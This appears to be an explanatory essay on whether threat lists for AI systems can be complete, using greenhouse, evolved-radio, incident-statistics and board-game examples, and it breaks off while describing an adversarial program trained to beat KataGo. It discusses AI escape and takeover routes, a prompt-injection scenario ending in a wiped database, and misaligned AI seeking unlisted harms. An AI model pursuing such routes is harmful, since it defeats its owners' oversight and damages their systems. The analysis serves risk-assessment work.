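# Which AI deployments allow a complete list of threats: from board-game engines to networked coding agents

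## Narrow and rich settings, and what a threat list is

A threat list is a written inventory of the ways a system could cause harm. People can complete such a list for some artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but nobody knows how to do so for others. If a tic-tac-toe program can do nothing except mark squares, a person could check every arrangement of the board. Each of the nine squares is blank or holds one of two marks, so there are at most 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements, and the worst the program can do is win the game. An AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) that can type commands into an internet-connected computer has far more options. A single line of 100 ordinary keyboard characters can take more than 10^197 forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the rest include commands that delete files, send mail, spend money or fetch other programs. Their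 effects also depend on machines and people elsewhere, most of them unknown to the agent's owner.

### Hazards, threats and lists

The vocabulary for such inventories comes from two older fields, safety engineering and computer security, whose terms don't quite match. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) follows an international safety standard in defining a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. If the agent holds a password to a company's customer database, that access is a hazard. If the agent runs a command that wipes the database, that is a hazardous event. The risk combines how likely the wipe is with how much the company would lose.

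Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) reserves the security term "threat" for events that can damage a system's confidentiality (who can read its data), integrity (whether the data are sound) or availability (whether the system runs). Khlaaf is strict because security methods are designed to protect a system from attackers, and so may overlook the harm a system does to the world by working as designed, which is a concern of safety work. Few people use the word so strictly. The security glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than twenty definitions of "threat" from NIST's own publications. Most cover any circumstance or event that could hurt an organisation through its information systems. One equates a threat with the likelihood of a harmful event, which a safety engineer would call part of the risk.

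The meaning of "threat modelling" has loosened in the same way. NIST's *threat modeling* entry covers the attack and defence sides of a thing such as a host or a piece of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) widens the term to anticipating how an AI system could be exploited, misused "or otherwise cause harm", which includes the harm that worried Khlaaf. Feakins and colleagues observe that what their own field calls a hazardous event is roughly what AI safety researchers call a "threat model".

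In that wider usage, a threat model describes who or what could cause a given harm, by what route and under what conditions. For example, an outsider hides an instruction in a web page, and the agent reads the page while looking up documentation, mistakes the instruction for an order from its owner, and wipes the database. A threat list is a collection of such descriptions. It is complete if every harmful outcome within the system's reach falls under some entry. Safety engineers keep a similar list, called a hazard log, to track which hazards they still have to deal with. Managers keep a risk register, which Bengio and colleagues define as a repository of "all risks" with their priorities, owners and mitigation plans, though it is hard to include every risk.

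Completeness also depends on what people decide before they start the list. They have to specify where the system will operate and how bad an outcome must be to count. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess its risk in the abstract, and she proposes that developers first define the specific conditions under which it is supposed to work. Feakins and colleagues discuss an influential proposal that counts only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A list based on that proposal could be complete and still omit a chatbot's tendency to flatter users, which might psychologically harm some of them. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal is a hazard only when it causes billions of dollars in damage, and who should decide.

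### What makes a setting rich

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, distinguishes rich settings, or domains, like the networked agent's from narrow ones like the tic-tac-toe program's. A setting is rich if it meets two conditions. First, its search space is too large and irregular for people to find all the best strategies by searching. Second, its known mechanics give people no easy way to place an absolute bound on what can happen in it, or on what someone with a goal could achieve. If either condition fails, the setting is narrow. The distinction is relative to the intelligence of whoever is looking, so tic-tac-toe may well be rich for a three-year-old.

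The second condition seems to matter more than the first. The rules of chess allow far too many positions for anyone to go through, but we can tell without searching any games that a bishop that starts on a light square will never stand on a dark one. Bounds of this kind can hold even in otherwise open-ended settings. Chemists keep finding surprising reactions, but no mixture of ordinary, non-radioactive reagents will turn lead into gold.

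Taking a game "purely as a set of rules" is a large assumption. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky describes "logical" chess as a universe containing only the board and two players who can affect it only through their moves, with the rules of chess as the laws of physics. Real-world chess also has a table, a clock, a room and an opponent who can be frightened. He sketches an order of settings from narrow to rich, with no scale: logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess, logical Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the internet and the real world. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above logical Go, even though it has only nine squares and a Go board has 361 points and some 10^172 conceivable arrangements, because the real-world setting includes everything outside the grid, such as the physical players and board.

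Yudkowsky, who wrote much of the material on AI for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, goes further and argues that only an imagined game can be indisputably narrow, because everything physical interacts with everything else. Even a pebble thrown on Earth exerts a pull on the Moon. Taken literally, this would make the distinction useless, because no actual machine would qualify. But Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* concedes in a draft comment that the pebble's pull does not seem "usefully controllable", because a machine could not isolate any effect on the Moon that it could steer. A physical connection therefore matters for a threat list only if it can be used.

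Two similar terms are easy to confuse with these. Bengio and colleagues use "open-ended domains" for environments with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use. This matches the first half of Yudkowsky's definition but omits the half about bounds. They also define "narrow AI" as a system designed for one task or a few very similar ones. A narrow AI need not work in a narrow setting. For example, they count a system that ranks web search results as narrow AI, but its rankings can influence anyone who searches.

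### Moves that nobody can predict

In a setting too large to search, people who face a stronger player cannot say what it will do next. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the predicted move. Its programmers could not play that well, so in building it they had given up the ability to foresee its moves. The Arbital page *Vinge's Principle*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, restricts the argument to domains too complicated for perfect play. This excludes tic-tac-toe, where people already know the best play and no opponent can improve on it.

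A reader objected beneath the article that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper. That is true in theory, and it would count as prediction "without machine aid", as the principle requires. But it is little help to someone writing a threat list, because working through the program by hand is just running it again, far more slowly. For the networked agent, one would also have to work out what every website and person it deals with will send back.

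Unpredictable moves can still lead to a predictable result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose a spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, say 5% to each of twenty, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The spectator's forecasts for each move are then identical for the two programs, but the spectator can still predict that Deep Blue will probably win and RandomBlue will probably lose. When Deep Blue makes a move that its opponent thought unlikely, the opponent should expect to do worse than before, because the move presumably has a strength the opponent missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

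So it might be feasible to list harmful results even where listing harmful moves is hopeless. But an observer can predict only the result that the system is steering towards, and harm often comes from its other effects. Someone who is sure that a coding agent will get a failing test to pass still knows very little about what it will change or delete along the way.

### Cognitive uncontainability

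Unpredictable moves are part of a broader condition, which *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines as being unable to hold all of an agent's possible strategies in one's mind, or to predict sharply what it can and cannot do. The condition depends on the setting as much as on the agent. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, but the novice can easily contain it in the larger world, knowing that it will not reach out and upset the pieces.

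The agent does not have to be smarter than the people watching it. Yudkowsky allows for a system that is less competent than a human overall but searches a part of the space that humans handle badly, and he thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things involve such systems. This half of the idea seems more useful here because it applies to systems that nobody would call superhuman.

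His example of containment is tic-tac-toe, where a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. He notes that containment would fail if the player could use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the opponent in the face. Its options would then have included actions in the real world from the start, and a list of the nine squares would not have covered them.

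An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can win by means that people would not recognise even after glimpsing them, because they lack the relevant facts. Someone in the 11th century, asked how to cool a house, might suggest running river water over its surfaces. If they saw a drawing of an air conditioner, without an explanation or demonstration, they would not recognise it as a solution, because they do not know how pressure relates to temperature. With more time, a reviewer might add a threat that colleagues forgot to list, but a reviewer who lacks the relevant facts could read the correct entry and strike it out as harmless.

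How much the air conditioner example proves is debatable. It shows that such gaps can exist between people with much the same brains. But many people needed centuries of experiment to open that gap, and the example doesn't show how quickly a machine could open another, or whether it could do so without experiments of its own.

### The claim that almost all real settings are rich

Yudkowsky claims that almost all real-world problems occupy rich domains, or might for all anyone knows, because most real things are entangled with many others. He supports this in Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* with a list of ways to win a physical game of chess. A player could choose a move that is especially likely to fool this particular opponent, annoy the opponent, or try to cause a lapse of memory. The player could also offer a bribe of candy or future wins, drug or shoot the opponent,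 switch pieces while nobody is looking, pay off the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. A machine could turn badly designed circuits into a radio, reach a wireless network, build a smarter agent on the internet, and have that agent rearrange the universe to look as though the game had been won. The last item, achieving whatever winning was supposed to achieve by "some entirely different path", is presumably there to show that the list has no end.

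The list is mixed evidence. Any program that plays chess against people can try the fooling move, since it requires only legal chess, while drugging the opponent requires hands and a drug. The list shows how much a capable agent could do if it were free to act in the room, but it doesn't identify which of these things a given machine could do.

Yudkowsky knew that "almost all" and "might be" were vague, so he offered an operational version, in which every superintelligence whose options are more complicated than those of a "Zermelo-Fraenkel provability Oracle" should be treated as having at least a 1/3 probability of being cognitively uncontainable. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is the usual set of axioms for mathematics, and the oracle is an imagined machine that only answers questions about what can be proved from them. This version is much weaker than the headline claim. It covers only superintelligences,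 so nothing follows from it about an existing chess engine or factory controller, and it allows a probability of up to 2/3 that people could contain the superintelligence. The 1/3 is not based on a calculation. It reads best as a rule of caution, in keeping with his advice that designers should flag every time they rely on a setting being narrow. The replies to the claim are mostly about what limits a machine's reach, and they belong with the question of how to test a list for completeness.

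These are short notes, and some are unfinished. The article on rich real-world domains is still marked "Work in progress" and "fill this out". The definitions are useful and the chess list is memorable, but they are not a worked-out theory supported by results.

Listing every threat is difficult in practice, regardless of the theory. Feakins and colleagues write that it is currently unclear which hazardous events developers of the most capable models ought to identify, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question how to account for unknown risks that existing techniques capture poorly. Yet many safety rules depend on specified triggers. If-then commitments, for example, are promises to take a stated protective step if a stated capability or event is observed. Such rules protect only against the threats they list. Suppose the agent's owner sets alarms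 for a stolen password, a wiped database and an overspent budget. If the agent posts the company's unpublished accounts on a public forum, no alarm sounds and the owner's screen looks normal.

At least one AI developer has promised in its safety framework to make a compelling case that it has evaluated every threat model carrying a substantial amount of risk, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The reviewers took this as a sincere attempt to cover the full range of threats. They still scored the framework at 25% on that criterion, because the developer had published neither its risk models nor its list of scenarios. They gave it zero on whether it brought in outsiders to look for kinds of risk not yet on the list.

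## How to tell whether a threat list can be complete

Even if the developer had published its scenarios, the reviewers could not have found any gaps just by reading the list. They would have had to work out from the system itself what it can affect, and then compare the result with the list.

### A condition for completeness

Suppose a program waters a small greenhouse by deciding every hour whether to open a valve. The water comes from a 200-litre barrel that a gardener refills each morning. The program also shows the gardener messages on a screen.

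Let C be the set of the program's channels, meaning every path by which its outputs change something outside it. Here C contains the valve and the screen. Let R(C) be the set of all outcomes the program can bring about through those channels, alone or in combination. If C includes every channel, R(C) is the program's effective option space. Its nominal option space is smaller and contains only the actions its designers intended, which are the 2^24 = 16,777,216 possible daily watering schedules. If the screen wrongly shows an empty barrel and the gardener adds more water, that extra water is part of the effective option space but isn't on any schedule.

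Let H be the set of outcomes that people have decided to count as harmful. A greenhouse valve cannot cause most of them, such as wars and bank failures. A threat list L therefore only has to cover the harms that are also in R(C). It is complete if every outcome in R(C) ∩ H falls under at least one entry of L.

We can check the list against a larger set that contains R(C) and is easier to describe, so we don't need to know R(C) exactly. For example, the valve can't release more than 200 litres between refills, so a list that covers all the harm that 200 litres of water or a lack of water could do also covers all the harm the valve could do. Some entries may describe things that can't happen, which wastes effort but leaves no gap in the list.

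Adding a channel can only enlarge R(C), so a complete list may become incomplete when somebody connects the program to email. The list also has to cover what the channels can do together. In a day, the valve alone can put one barrel of water on the floor and the screen alone can put none, but together they could put three there if false messages persuade the gardener to refill the barrel two extra times.

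### Why the entries have to be outcomes

An entry such as "the plants dry out" covers every schedule that leaves them too dry, including schedules nobody has thought of. A list of the bad schedules could run to millions of lines. A single command from the networked agent has more than 10^197 possible forms, so no one could list all the harmful ones, but the entry "the agent wipes the customer database" covers every command that does so.

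A list with the single entry "something bad happens" is complete for any system, because that entry covers all of H. But an entry is useful only if it is narrow enough for someone to say what keeps that outcome out of reach, or to admit that nothing does. The test therefore requires a search for these limits as well as a complete list.

1. List the channels. These include side effects such as heat and noise as well as intended outputs. Signals that reach the system belong here too, because they can change what it is able to do.
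2. Follow each channel to what it touches, and then to what those things touch. The valve leads to the soil, the floor and whatever stands on the floor. The screen leads to the gardener, who can do anything a gardener can do.
3. Name the outcome classes, meaning the kinds of harmful result that could follow. Engineers have formal methods for this step, such as the HAZOP studies common in chemical plants.
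4. Find the enforced limit on each class, a restriction from outside that the system cannot change. A rule in the program's own code doesn't qualify if the program can rewrite it.
5. Ask what must stay true for each limit to hold, and write it down.

For the greenhouse, the results might look like this:

| Outcome class | Enforced limit | What must stay true |
|---|---|---|
| The plants dry out | None, since the program can keep the valve shut | (open class) |
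| More than 200 litres reach the floor in a day | The size of the barrel | The gardener refills it once a day, whatever the screen shows, and nobody connects a hose |
| Water reaches the electrical sockets | The sockets are higher than 200 litres could rise | The same, and nobody leaves an extension lead on the floor |
| The gardener does something harmful because of a false message | None known | (open class) |

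A list can be complete while some of its classes remain open. The owner knows that the plants may dry out and can check on them. The last row is more troubling, because "something harmful" is nearly as vague as "something bad happens". Replacing the free text with three fixed lights, for example, could narrow it, since that would leave far fewer ways to mislead anyone. The test tends to fail at the second step, when a channel leads to a person or a network and nobody can say in detail what lies beyond it.

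### Three ways to close an outcome class

Exhaustive search is the most direct method. Someone could run all 16.8 million daily schedules through a model of the soil and see which ones drown the plants. At a thousand schedules a second, this would take less than five hours. If none of them drowns the plants and the model is right, this class of threat can be ruled out. But if the model assumes dry soil, the result doesn't apply to a greenhouse with a leaking roof. The search also quickly becomes impractical as the problem grows, since a week has 2^168 possible schedules, or about 4 × 10^50.

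People can also enforce a limit from outside the program. A mechanical timer on the pipe, with no connection to the program, could shut off the water after two hours of flow a day. People would then not have to understand the program or predict its choices, but they would need to know that the timer works, that no output of the program can interfere with it, and that the gardener won't find it a nuisance and remove it.

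The remaining way is to rely on a known physical law. A barrel cannot supply more water than somebody put into it. A less obvious bound applies to pinball. Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, so an initial error the width of an atom (roughly 0.1 nanometres) becomes about 2.4 centimetres, comparable to the size of the disks. No player, however intelligent, could plan a shot beyond that point. Heninger and Johnson (2023) observe in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that a limit on a superintelligence with unlimited computing power also applies to anything less intelligent. A physical bound therefore doesn't need to be proved again for each new system.

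A law closes an outcome class only if every route to the outcome would break that law. Heninger's result closes the class "the player reliably hits a chosen disk after the twelfth bounce", but not "the player gets a high score", because the player could open the cabinet and move the ball by hand. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* similarly accepts that nobody can forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead, but denies that limits like this would stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity and taking over. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that a system asked for plans would produce ones that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

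### A circuit that became a radio

Mistakes in the first step are the hardest to notice, because the later steps can look sound even when a channel is missing. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the best-documented example. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. He built a board with ten transistors that a computer could connect in different ways through programmable switches. An evolutionary algorithm proposed circuits, the computer set each one up on the board and scored its output, and the algorithm bred new circuits from the best.

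The target was 25,000 cycles a second. Transistors wired together at random hardly ever oscillate, so to get started Layzell had to reward a strong output signal even when it was only noise. Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. But an oscilloscope showed that some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, with the circuit board's copper tracks serving as an aerial. The signals were steady enough to score well while the system took its measurements, over two-thousandths of a second.

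Other circuits depended on things even less likely to appear on a list. One group worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current was flowing through it to ground. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a neighbouring workbench. An engineer listing the channels beforehand would probably have included the transistors, switches, power supply and output wire, but not the soldering iron.

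Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could have produced the radio. To simulate a sensor, a programmer has to specify how each stimulus affects it and leaves out whatever seems irrelevant, which fixes C in advance. When they simulated one of the working oscillators, including all the stray electrical effects they expected in the real one, it didn't oscillate. For the same reason, testing an AI system in a simulated environment can show that the listed channels are under control, but it cannot reveal an unlisted one.

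Some of the stories people tell about this case go further than the evidence. Yudkowsky's list of ways to win a real-world game of chess includes a machine making badly designed circuits behave as a radio to reach a wireless network, but the circuits in this case only received signals. They harmed nobody, and Bird and Layzell say that circuits of this kind often fail when conditions change. They also say that such a device must operate in the physical world, and that its parts must have no fixed roles and must respond to many kinds of stimulus. The parts of ordinary digital chips mostly do have fixed roles, because designers force each element to settle at a high or low value. Layzell had deliberately removed that kind of constraint. Unlisted physical channels are therefore a greater worry for hardware that is free to find its own design than for a fixed program on a conventional chip.

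### Counting the types nobody has seen

Once a system has run for a while, its incident log provides a rough statistical check. Suppose the log contains 200 incidents sorted into types, with 14 types that occurred once and 7 that occurred twice. How likely is the next incident to be of a type that isn't in the log?

Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), estimating it goes back to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The Good–Turing estimator divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. Here it gives 14/200, or 7%.

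Counting the types seen once shows how often an incident would have been a surprise, given the rest of the log. If we remove one of the 200 incidents from the log and treat it as the next to arrive, it will look new only when no other incident shares its type. That is true of 14 of the 200, or 7%.

A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the minimum number of unseen types as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of types that occurred once and f₂ is the number that occurred twice. In the example, this is 14²/(2 × 7) = 14.

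To derive the formula, suppose each type turns up at random, λ times on average over the period of the log, where λ can differ between types. The chance of seeing a type no times is e^(−λ), once is λe^(−λ), and twice is λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding these up over all types gives the expected values of f₀ (the number of unseen types), f₁ and f₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these expected values satisfy f₁² ≤ 2f₀f₂, so f₀ ≥ f₁²/(2f₂). The two sides are equal only if every type is equally common. Some types of real incident are much more common than others, so the true number of unseen types is usually higher than this bound.

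The true number of unseen categories can be much higher than Chao's formula estimates. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) describes a case in which a language model answered the same question about oil producers 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which appeared once and two twice. To compare estimates, the researchers assumed that another 21 meanings existed, each with a 1% chance of appearing. Good–Turing estimated the total probability of the unseen meanings at 3/15 = 20%, very close to the assumed 21%. Chao's formula estimated that there were 2.25 unseen meanings, against the assumed 21.

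Good–Turing can also be quite inaccurate when the log is small. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case average squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n for n observations. With 200 incidents, that is a typical error of about 5.5 percentage points in the worst case, not much smaller than the 7% estimate itself.

Both estimates also depend on how people sort the incidents into types. If a clerk decides that two of the types seen once are the same, the log has 12 types seen once and 8 seen twice. The Good–Turing estimate falls to 6%, and Chao's minimum drops from 14 to 9. If the clerk files all 200 incidents under "something bad happened", the Good–Turing estimate falls to zero. Neither formula accounts for severity, so the next new type could be a nuisance or a disaster.

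### When the agent chooses where to look

Both estimates assume that incidents are independent draws from one unchanging source. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery through AI, explains that the Good–Turing figure is the chance that another sample from the current generator will be new. If the owner retrains the system or gives it another tool, the incidents already logged came from a different source.

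A bigger problem arises when the system learns from what it finds and chooses where to look next. Software testers have studied this in fuzzing, where a program is fed large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any cause errors. Blackbox fuzzers ignore earlier results when they generate the next input, while greybox fuzzers use them, for example by making small changes to inputs that reached a new part of the code. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimators "systematically and substantially" understate the remaining risk for greybox fuzzers, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search goes on. They call this effect adaptive bias. An engineer who relied on the estimators to decide when to stop might need to test for orders of magnitude longer.

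Böhme's earlier *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, was more reassuring. In its analysis, the bias shrinks as discoveries slow down and disappears in the limit. But a fuzzer searches one fixed program, which eventually has little left to find. An agent that deals with websites and people has no fixed target, and its owners also keep changing the situation.

Suppose the operators block every type of incident seen among the 200, and all the blocks work. The estimate from the log is still a 7% chance that the next incident will be of a new type, but the correct figure is now 100%, because no known type can recur. An agent that still has the same goal also has reason to try new routes once its old ones are blocked. The log is therefore better evidence that a list is incomplete than that it is complete. Fourteen types seen only once are a good reason to expect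 more types, while a log with no such types mainly shows that the same kinds of incident have kept recurring.

### Events that nobody has imagined

A log holds only events that have happened, but people can imagine others. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophic events into those already observed, those imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined, which it labels *solus Deus scit*, or "God alone knows". In its model, the total risk is the sum of the risks from all three groups, and events move only from unimagined to imagined to observed. A safety standard relevant to robots has a category similar to the third group, called unknown unsafe scenarios.

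Carpenter and colleagues want institutions to speed up this movement. One team would write a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how often it might happen and how much it would cost. Keeping the groups separate would let the underwriters give a frightening but implausible story a low probability. The groups would then publish the results and start on another story. The proposal is modelled on a US terrorism insurance programme that asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, where nothing of the kind had ever happened.

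The benefit is easy to calculate within the model. Suppose an imagined event would happen λ times a year and cost ξ on average, and an analyst who skipped the exercise would still have noticed a fraction π of that risk. The analyst would then underestimate annual losses by (1 − π)λξ. If the event happens once in fifty years and costs $1 billion, and the analyst notices a quarter of the risk, the shortfall is $15 million a year.

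This comparison leaves out the unimagined events, because neither analyst can detect them. The model can show that a list is improving, but it can't measure how much is still missing. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that people who have done the exercise may become overconfident and underestimate what remains. They also point out that a misaligned AI system (one with goals its developers didn't intend) might favour harms that humans have not yet imagined. Each new entry could then push the system towards a harm that isn't on the list, so they suggest keeping some of the stories private.

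Carpenter and colleagues' main claim about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, is that the relevant events "cannot be fully enumerated". They contrast this with medicine. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like and need to find out only how often the drug causes it. An earlier paper called it difficult to anticipate every plausible pathway to extreme harm, but they say "impossible" would be more accurate.

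They don't prove this claim, and the mathematics doesn't depend on it. The claim is also partly about pathways, while a complete list needs only classes of outcomes. They group AI catastrophes into broad types, such as attacks on energy systems and the release of new pathogens, but only as illustrations. They don't argue that every catastrophe would fit one of these types, and they give no limit that would rule any of them out. Their claim seems right, at least for now, for a system whose channels lead to the public internet. It has little bearing on the greenhouse, where the test can get much further.

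### Whether any physical setting passes

The test requires people to list every channel, and Yudkowsky's view that only an imagined game can be indisputably narrow implies that they never can. A real greenhouse controller, for example, warms the air, draws current from the mains and gives off faint radio waves. The evolved radio is a practical reason to take this objection seriously.

One answer is that the laws of physics still apply to a system that uses an unlisted channel. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that even a superintelligence with a better understanding of physics very likely wouldn't overturn laws that people already know. The barrel holds 200 litres whether the program opens the valve normally or by some trick with radio waves. Unlike a limit on a single channel, a limit on the outcome can still work if the list of channels is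 wrong. It is therefore better to use a small barrel than to rely on a rule about what signals the program may send to the valve.

This answer only works for outcomes that a well-tested law limits directly. Physics is almost no use for predicting what a gardener will do after reading a persuasive message. "Very likely" also depends on a judgement about which parts of today's knowledge will last, and people in earlier centuries would have got some of those judgements wrong. Still, getting 300 litres out of a 200-litre barrel would take a far stranger discovery than cooling a house with an electric motor.

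The other answer is that whether a list is complete depends on how capable the system is. Let R(C, s) be the outcomes that system s can bring about through the channels C. If a stronger system t can do everything s can, then R(C, t) includes everything in R(C, s). A list that is complete for t is therefore complete for s, but the reverse may not hold. The greenhouse program does produce radio emissions, but if the program can neither control nor measure them, its owner can reasonably leave them off the list.

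Capability in this sense depends on the opportunity to experiment as well as on intelligence. The evolutionary algorithm contained no knowledge of radio and was far less intelligent than any engineer, but it arrived at an aerial because it could test many circuits on real hardware and keep those that scored well. Anyone deciding whether to ignore a physical channel should therefore ask whether the system can experiment with it and learn from the results. A fairly simple program that is free to experiment might learn to use the channel, which a fixed program that gets no feedback has no way to do.

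But leaving out the radio waves because the program can't use them is different from closing an outcome class. The barrel holds 200 litres whatever model the owner installs, while the omission of radio waves relies on a weakness of the present system, so it belongs among the assumptions in the fifth step. That assumption lapses when the owner installs a more capable model, and the owner then has to go through the channels again. In areas where capability is growing quickly, as measurements suggest it is in hacking, an assumption like this may last only months.

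## Board-game engines

A board-game engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move. Of all real AI systems, it comes closest to Yudkowsky's logical chess. If people can complete a threat list for any deployment, they should be able to do it for this one.

### From a position to a legal move

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, is a useful example because researchers have both documented and attacked it. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. A chain of stones with no empty point next to it comes off the board, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

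*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how KataGo chooses a move. A neural network takes the position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to explore a tree of possible continuations. It follows moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, the search uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there, and the process repeats. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before it moves.

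KataGo has at most 362 possible outputs per turn, however many positions it searches, because a player can only choose one of the board's 361 points or pass. The software that runs the match can check each output against the rules.

Checking moves outside the engine matters because some models produce moves the way a chatbot produces words, without built-in rules. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a test in which an attacker plays only legal moves but picks the one most likely to draw an illegal reply. A referee program that refuses illegal moves prevents them from giving the model an advantage. Without a referee, the model's moves are legal only as far as it learned the rules in training.

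### Three outcomes, or four

A chess game can only end in a win, a loss or a draw, even if nobody could have predicted how it would go. Every game must end, because the international rules stop it once each side has made 75 moves without a pawn move or a capture. Each pawn move or capture restarts the count, and a game has room for at most 118 such stretches. *The maximum length of a chess game under the 2023 FIDE Laws* (2026) proves that the longest possible game has 17,697 single moves, three fewer than 118 × 150.

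The possible outcomes of a Go game are harder to list. Players could sometimes capture and recapture a single stone forever, in a situation called a ko, so the rules forbid immediate recapture. But with three kos on the board, players can still repeat a longer cycle, and *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) notes that this occasionally happens in professional games. Some rule sets then declare no result, a fourth outcome that someone listing wins, losses and draws could easily forget. The Chinese rules, as written, prevent such cycles by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. Since the number of positions is finite, the game must eventually end.

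So the list of threats for a bare engine is short. For somebody who relies on the engine to play well, the entry "the engine loses" covers every losing game, however strange. Whether anything can prevent a loss depends on whether people have solved the game.

### Solved games

A game can be solved at three main levels. It is ultra-weakly solved if people know the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it. It is weakly solved if they also have a strategy that achieves that result from the starting position, and strongly solved if they know the result from every position that can arise.

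| Game | Legal positions | Solved? |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 | Strongly (a draw) |
| Checkers | about 5 × 10^20 | Weakly, in 2007 (a draw) |
| Othello | about 10^28 | Weakly, in 2023 (a draw) |
| Chess | about 4.8 × 10^44 | No |
| Go, 19 × 19 | about 2.1 × 10^170 | No |

The tic-tac-toe figure comes from *A Technique to Create Weaker Abstract Board Game Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and falls to 765 if rotations and reflections count as the same position. For chess, *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) starts from a set of 8.7 × 10^45 positions that includes every legal one. Tromp drew two million of these at random, and for each one he and his helpers found either a game that leads to it or a proof that no game does. About 5.5% were legal. The Go figure is an exact count with 171 digits, which Tromp announced in 2016 in *Number of Legal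 19x19 positions calculated*. It includes every arrangement in which each chain of stones touches an empty point, though one reader doubted that all of these could arise in actual play.

Solving checkers took from 1989 to 2007. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) calculated the result of every position with one piece, then two, up to ten, which gave them a database of 39 trillion positions. A separate program searched forward from the start of the game until its lines of play reached positions in the database. The resulting program gets at least a draw against any opponent.

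A proof that one side need not lose can skip most of the game, because the program needs only one good reply to each possible move by the opponent. Othello offers about ten choices a move for 58 moves, or 10^58 possible games. Considering only one choice on every other move cuts that to about 10^29, and clever searching cuts it much further. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, reports examining about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, or roughly one in every 6.5 billion positions.

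Solving a game removes "the engine loses" from the list of threats, at least for a program that follows the solution from the first move. This guarantee is only as reliable as the computation behind it. Takizawa accepts that a processor or memory fault can't be ruled out entirely, though he ran most of the work on machines with error-correcting memory and published the code so that others could repeat it.

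A solution also applies only to the exact rules the program used. Researchers have solved Go on boards of up to 30 points, mostly under a simplified rule about repetition. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) solved many of these boards again under the stricter Chinese rule. The value stayed the same on nearly all of them. But on the 4 × 7 board, Black's margin under perfect play fell from 28 points to 12, and the published best line of play fails partway through.

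None of this helps much with full-sized Go or chess. Going through every legal chess position at a billion positions a second would take about 1.5 × 10^28 years. Takizawa speculates that chess might be the next major game to be weakly solved, but thinks this might require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

### How KataGo loses

In an unsolved game, a loss cannot be ruled out, however strong the engine is. KataGo plays far better than any human, and until 2022 there was little reason to think a weak player could beat it.

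Wang and colleagues trained a second program to beat KataGo. It could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but during training it could query a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began by playing randomly against an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it started winning. Ordinary engines learn by playing against themselves, but this one learned only from games against KataGo, so its training did not reward general skill at Go.

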